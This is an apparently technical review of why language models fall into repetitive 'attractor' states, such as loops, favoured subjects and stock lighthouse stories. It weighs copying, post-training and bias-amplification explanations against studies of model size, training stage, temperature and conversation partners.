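If post-training narrows a model's outputs, the themes it favours should depend on its fine-tuning data and differ between training stages. If attractors come from two models amplifying a bias they share, pairing one of them with a model that has different biases should weaken the theme. If the cause is a lack of outside input, the effect of one interruption should wear off, but a steady supply of new text should keep the model from settling into an attractor.

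| What changes | Mechanism | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Predictable text | Larger models narrow less | Mixed: larger reasoning models loop less, but larger assistants are more certain about their own text |
| Model size | Copying | Larger models copy more, so they loop more | Contradicted |
| Model size | Post-training | Sizes from one family share favourites | Mostly borne out |
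| Training stage | Predictable text | Base models narrow too | Contradicted at temperature 1 |
| Training stage | Copying | Base models loop too | Borne out |
| Training stage | Post-training | Separate answers become more alike | Borne out, mainly at SFT |
| Training stage | Post-training | Preference training makes conversations loop more | Contradicted in Olmo 3 |
| Training stage | Small biases | A new version can end somewhere else | Borne out for Claude |
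| Fine-tuning data | Copying | More repetitive data gives more repetition | Borne out |
| Fine-tuning data | Post-training | Favourites follow the data | Partly borne out |
| Fine-tuning data | Small biases | A slight tilt in the data decides where conversations end | Untested |
| Temperature | Predictable text | Entropy falls below temperature 1 and rises above it | Borne out in one base model |
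| Temperature | Copying | Loops are harder to leave at low temperatures | Borne out |
| Temperature | Post-training | Favourites survive higher temperatures | Borne out in one early model |
| Temperature | Small biases | Conversations end more alike at low temperatures | Untested |
| Partner | Predictable text | A model predicts a copy's text with more certainty | Borne out |
| Partner | Copying | Two different models can also loop | Borne out |
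| Partner | Small biases | A different partner weakens a model's theme | Partly borne out |
| Partner | No outside input | A different model adds variety | Borne out, on weak evidence |
| Outside input | Post-training | A set task hides the favourites | Partly borne out |
| Outside input | Small biases | Neutral text stops a theme from building up | Untested |
| Outside input | No outside input | One interruption wears off | Borne out |
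| Outside input | No outside input | A steady supply prevents settling | Untested |

Most of the predictions that remain untested are about small biases, because nobody has measured how much of a theme carries over from one message to the next.

A successful prediction is weak evidence for a mechanism if rival mechanisms predict the same thing. For example, several mechanisms predict more loops at low temperatures, so finding them doesn't favour copying over errors in learning. Model size is more informative because the mechanisms predict different effects from it.

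### What changes with model size

Larger models do copy arbitrary text more strongly. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put an unrelated word before a question, as in "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", and measured how much this raised the word's score as the next token. In one family of base models, the average rise was 0.82 for the smallest model (111 million parameters) and 1.97 for the largest (13 billion). If the other scores stayed the same, a rise of 0.82 would multiply the word's odds by e^0.82, or about 2.3, and a rise of 1.97 would multiply them by about 7.2.

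False statements showed the opposite trend. After "The capital of Germany is Munich", the score of a wrong answer such as "Munich" rose by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. Both trends also appeared in the Pythia models. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at continuing patterns and at discounting text that conflicts with facts learned in training, and that only the first ability matters when the text is meaningless.

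If copying strength determined how often models loop, larger models would loop more, because they copy more strongly. But Pipis and colleagues found that larger reasoning models loop less. Larger models could both copy more strongly and loop less if they start fewer loops because they recognise the right next step more often. They may still be no better at leaving a loop once it has begun.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that larger models are also affected by their own mistakes. When errors were inserted into the record of a model's earlier turns, the model was less accurate at turn 100 the more errors the record contained. This may be because a false claim about Germany conflicts with a fact the model has learned, whereas a record full of errors is mainly evidence of what kind of answers come next.

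The most common subjects in a model's output change little with model size. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 openly released models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", and sorted the continuations by subject. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Llama models wrote fiction and other literary text more often than any other subject, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

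The two sizes of GPT-OSS scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of subjects. Models within the Llama and Qwen families were also much alike, though DeepSeek's models differed more from each other. This fits the idea that a family's training recipe determines the subjects its models tend toward, but we can't tell from it whether post-training or base training is responsible, because models in one family usually share much of both.

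### How much each model repeats itself

The reader who compressed the February 2026 self-play transcripts provides the widest comparison of repetition:

| Model | How much its files shrank |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 | 9- to 12-fold |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12- and 15-fold |
| Qwen3 32B | 11-fold |
| Qwen3 235B | 15-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18-fold |
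| Qwen3 8B | 23-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34-fold |
| Olmo 3 SFT checkpoints | 17- to 57-fold |
| Trinity Large | 57-fold |

Most of the frontier models fall in a narrow range, while Trinity Large and many of the Olmo checkpoints repeat themselves far more. Model size doesn't explain the order, since the middle-sized of the three Qwen3 models has the lowest ratio, and the results for the smaller and larger Olmo 3 models overlap almost completely.

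Claude and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same ratios but settle on completely different subjects, with one saying goodbye and the other drafting procedures. A mechanism that explains only how much models repeat couldn't explain this difference.

The ratios are only a rough guide because the files differ in length and prompts, and most models have only one or two. Each model's conversations were also compressed together, so a file shrinks more if separate conversations open in the same way, even if none of them loops.

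Some of the clearest attractors also barely affect the compression ratio. When Claude exchanges single dashes for ten turns, those turns add too little text to change the ratio much. A model that repeats whole paragraphs for ten turns gets a much higher ratio. The comparison therefore probably understates how stuck Claude is.

Kwon and Zou measured repetition in a much larger sample, with 16,000 texts from each model. They counted a text as looping if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. DeepSeek models looped least often, in 1.9% of texts, compared with 10.3% for Qwen. But their loops began earliest, after about 3,000 characters on average, compared with 6,900 for GPT-OSS.

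More than 96% of the loops continued until the text reached its length limit. In the earlier two-state example, this corresponds to a low overall chance of leaving a loop, though the chance of entering one varies widely between model families. That fits the idea that copying sustains loops in all these models and something else starts them. However, the definition of a loop makes loops look more persistent than they are, because it excludes those that ended after two or three repetitions.

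Stock assistant phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 28% of Qwen's loops and 27% of GPT-OSS's, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Post-training may therefore supply the words that a copying circuit then repeats.

### Tracing a stock story to its training data

Assistants asked for a story often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 5,000 stories each from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and an Olmo 3 model, using only prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% and "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

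Because Olmo's training data is public, Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The 11 words were rare in the base training data. In the post-training data, 3,053 of the 78,958 stories (just under 4%) included at least one of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

A pattern this rare can still become dominant if each alternative is much rarer. Suppose 4% of stories follow the lighthouse pattern and the other 96% are spread evenly over 960 patterns, at 0.1% each. A typicality bias with γ = 2 squares these probabilities. The lighthouse pattern then has a weight of 0.04² = 0.0016, and the others together have 960 × 0.001² = 0.00096. Its share rises to 0.0016/0.00256, or 62.5%, and with γ = 3 it would be 98.5%. Preference training could therefore make a small group of similar stories dominant without many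 examples of them.

It is less certain that this happened in Olmo. The 11 words include "baker", "mayor" and "conductor", so many of the 3,053 stories may have nothing to do with lighthouses. For preference data, the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers contained the words just as often, that data would not train the model to favour them.

Other models also wrote part of the post-training data, so its lighthouse stories may result from a tendency those models already had. Retraining without the 3,053 stories would show whether they make Olmo more likely to write about lighthouses, but nobody has done this. Requesting stories from each released Olmo checkpoint would take less compute and show when the lighthouses appear.

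Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that the base model also plays a role, since a single example strengthened an image the model already favoured but couldn't establish an unfamiliar one. The lighthouse may likewise have been easy to strengthen.

### Similar answers, different endpoints

Models from different companies resemble one another in their answers to open-ended questions as well as in their stock stories. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 such questions, 50 times each, and compared the answers with an embedding model. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same question ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

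These similarities are less striking against a better baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest averages between models are therefore about what we would expect from different ideas on the same subject, although the highest suggest some real convergence.

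The figure of eight models falls between two extremes. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models, and if they had nothing in common, the 50 most similar answers might all come from one. Neither study has a usable human comparison, which matters because people have also long compared time to a river.

At first sight, the remaining similarity seems to conflict with Ko and Geiping's finding that self-play debates end in regions particular to each model. Part of the explanation is that they subtract the topic's average before comparing embeddings, while Jiang and colleagues don't. Suppose the embeddings of two answers, a and b, have a shared part s that comes from the prompt and separate parts d₁ and d₂ that come from the models. If all three parts have length 1 and are at right angles, the answers could be:

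a = √0.8 s + √0.2 d₁

b = √0.8 s + √0.2 d₂

The similarity of a and b is √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8. Removing the shared part leaves only the d₁ and d₂ terms, whose similarity is 0. So two models can score 0.8 when the shared part is included and 0 when it is removed.

Timing also matters, because *Artificial Hivemind* compares single answers, while the debates ran for 20 turns, long enough for amplified bias to widen small differences between models. Measuring similarity at every turn, before and after subtracting the topic's average, would show how much of the separation develops over time.

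Models may also share a pool of ideas but rank them differently. "Elias" and "Elara" both turn up in stories from many models, yet Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that each model had its own pattern of overused names, which also depended on the language. Em dashes are a well-known mark of AI text, but *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that how often models use them, and how easily prompts suppress them, varies greatly between companies. The paper argues that training data creates the habit and post-training sets its strength. How similar models look could therefore depend on whether we compare their lists of common choices or the choice each one makes most often.

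### Other differences between experiments

A difference between two models may come from how researchers ran them. Prompt wording alone can change a model's apparent favourite. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, then added an instruction to avoid clichés or the obvious choice. With the strongest versions of that instruction, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. A system prompt that one company adds and another doesn't could have a similar effect.

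The chat template, which marks where each participant's messages begin and end, also changes how models behave. Kwon and Zou left it out so that the models would continue the text. When they included it, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. We therefore can't use the looping rates they measured without the template to predict how often the same models would loop in conversation.

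Length limits can change which model seems more repetitive. An experiment with a 4,000-character limit would miss many of GPT-OSS's loops, which start late, but catch more of DeepSeek's. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* acknowledges that its 50-token limit on each message may have affected its results. That study also paired two models of similar capacity, so its results can't show what happens when a small model talks to a much larger one.

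Using the same sampling settings doesn't make two models equally random. If one model puts nearly all its probability on a single token, top-p sampling can remove every alternative, while a model that spreads its probability more widely still has several. Comparing the models over a range of temperatures is fairer than comparing them at a single shared setting.

A company can update a model without changing its name, so a later run may not use the same model. Researchers can avoid this by using openly released weights, as Kwon and Zou did. But the best-known attractors come from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Grok, which outsiders can usually run only through a company's service. They can't repeat those experiments exactly unless the company keeps the old versions available.
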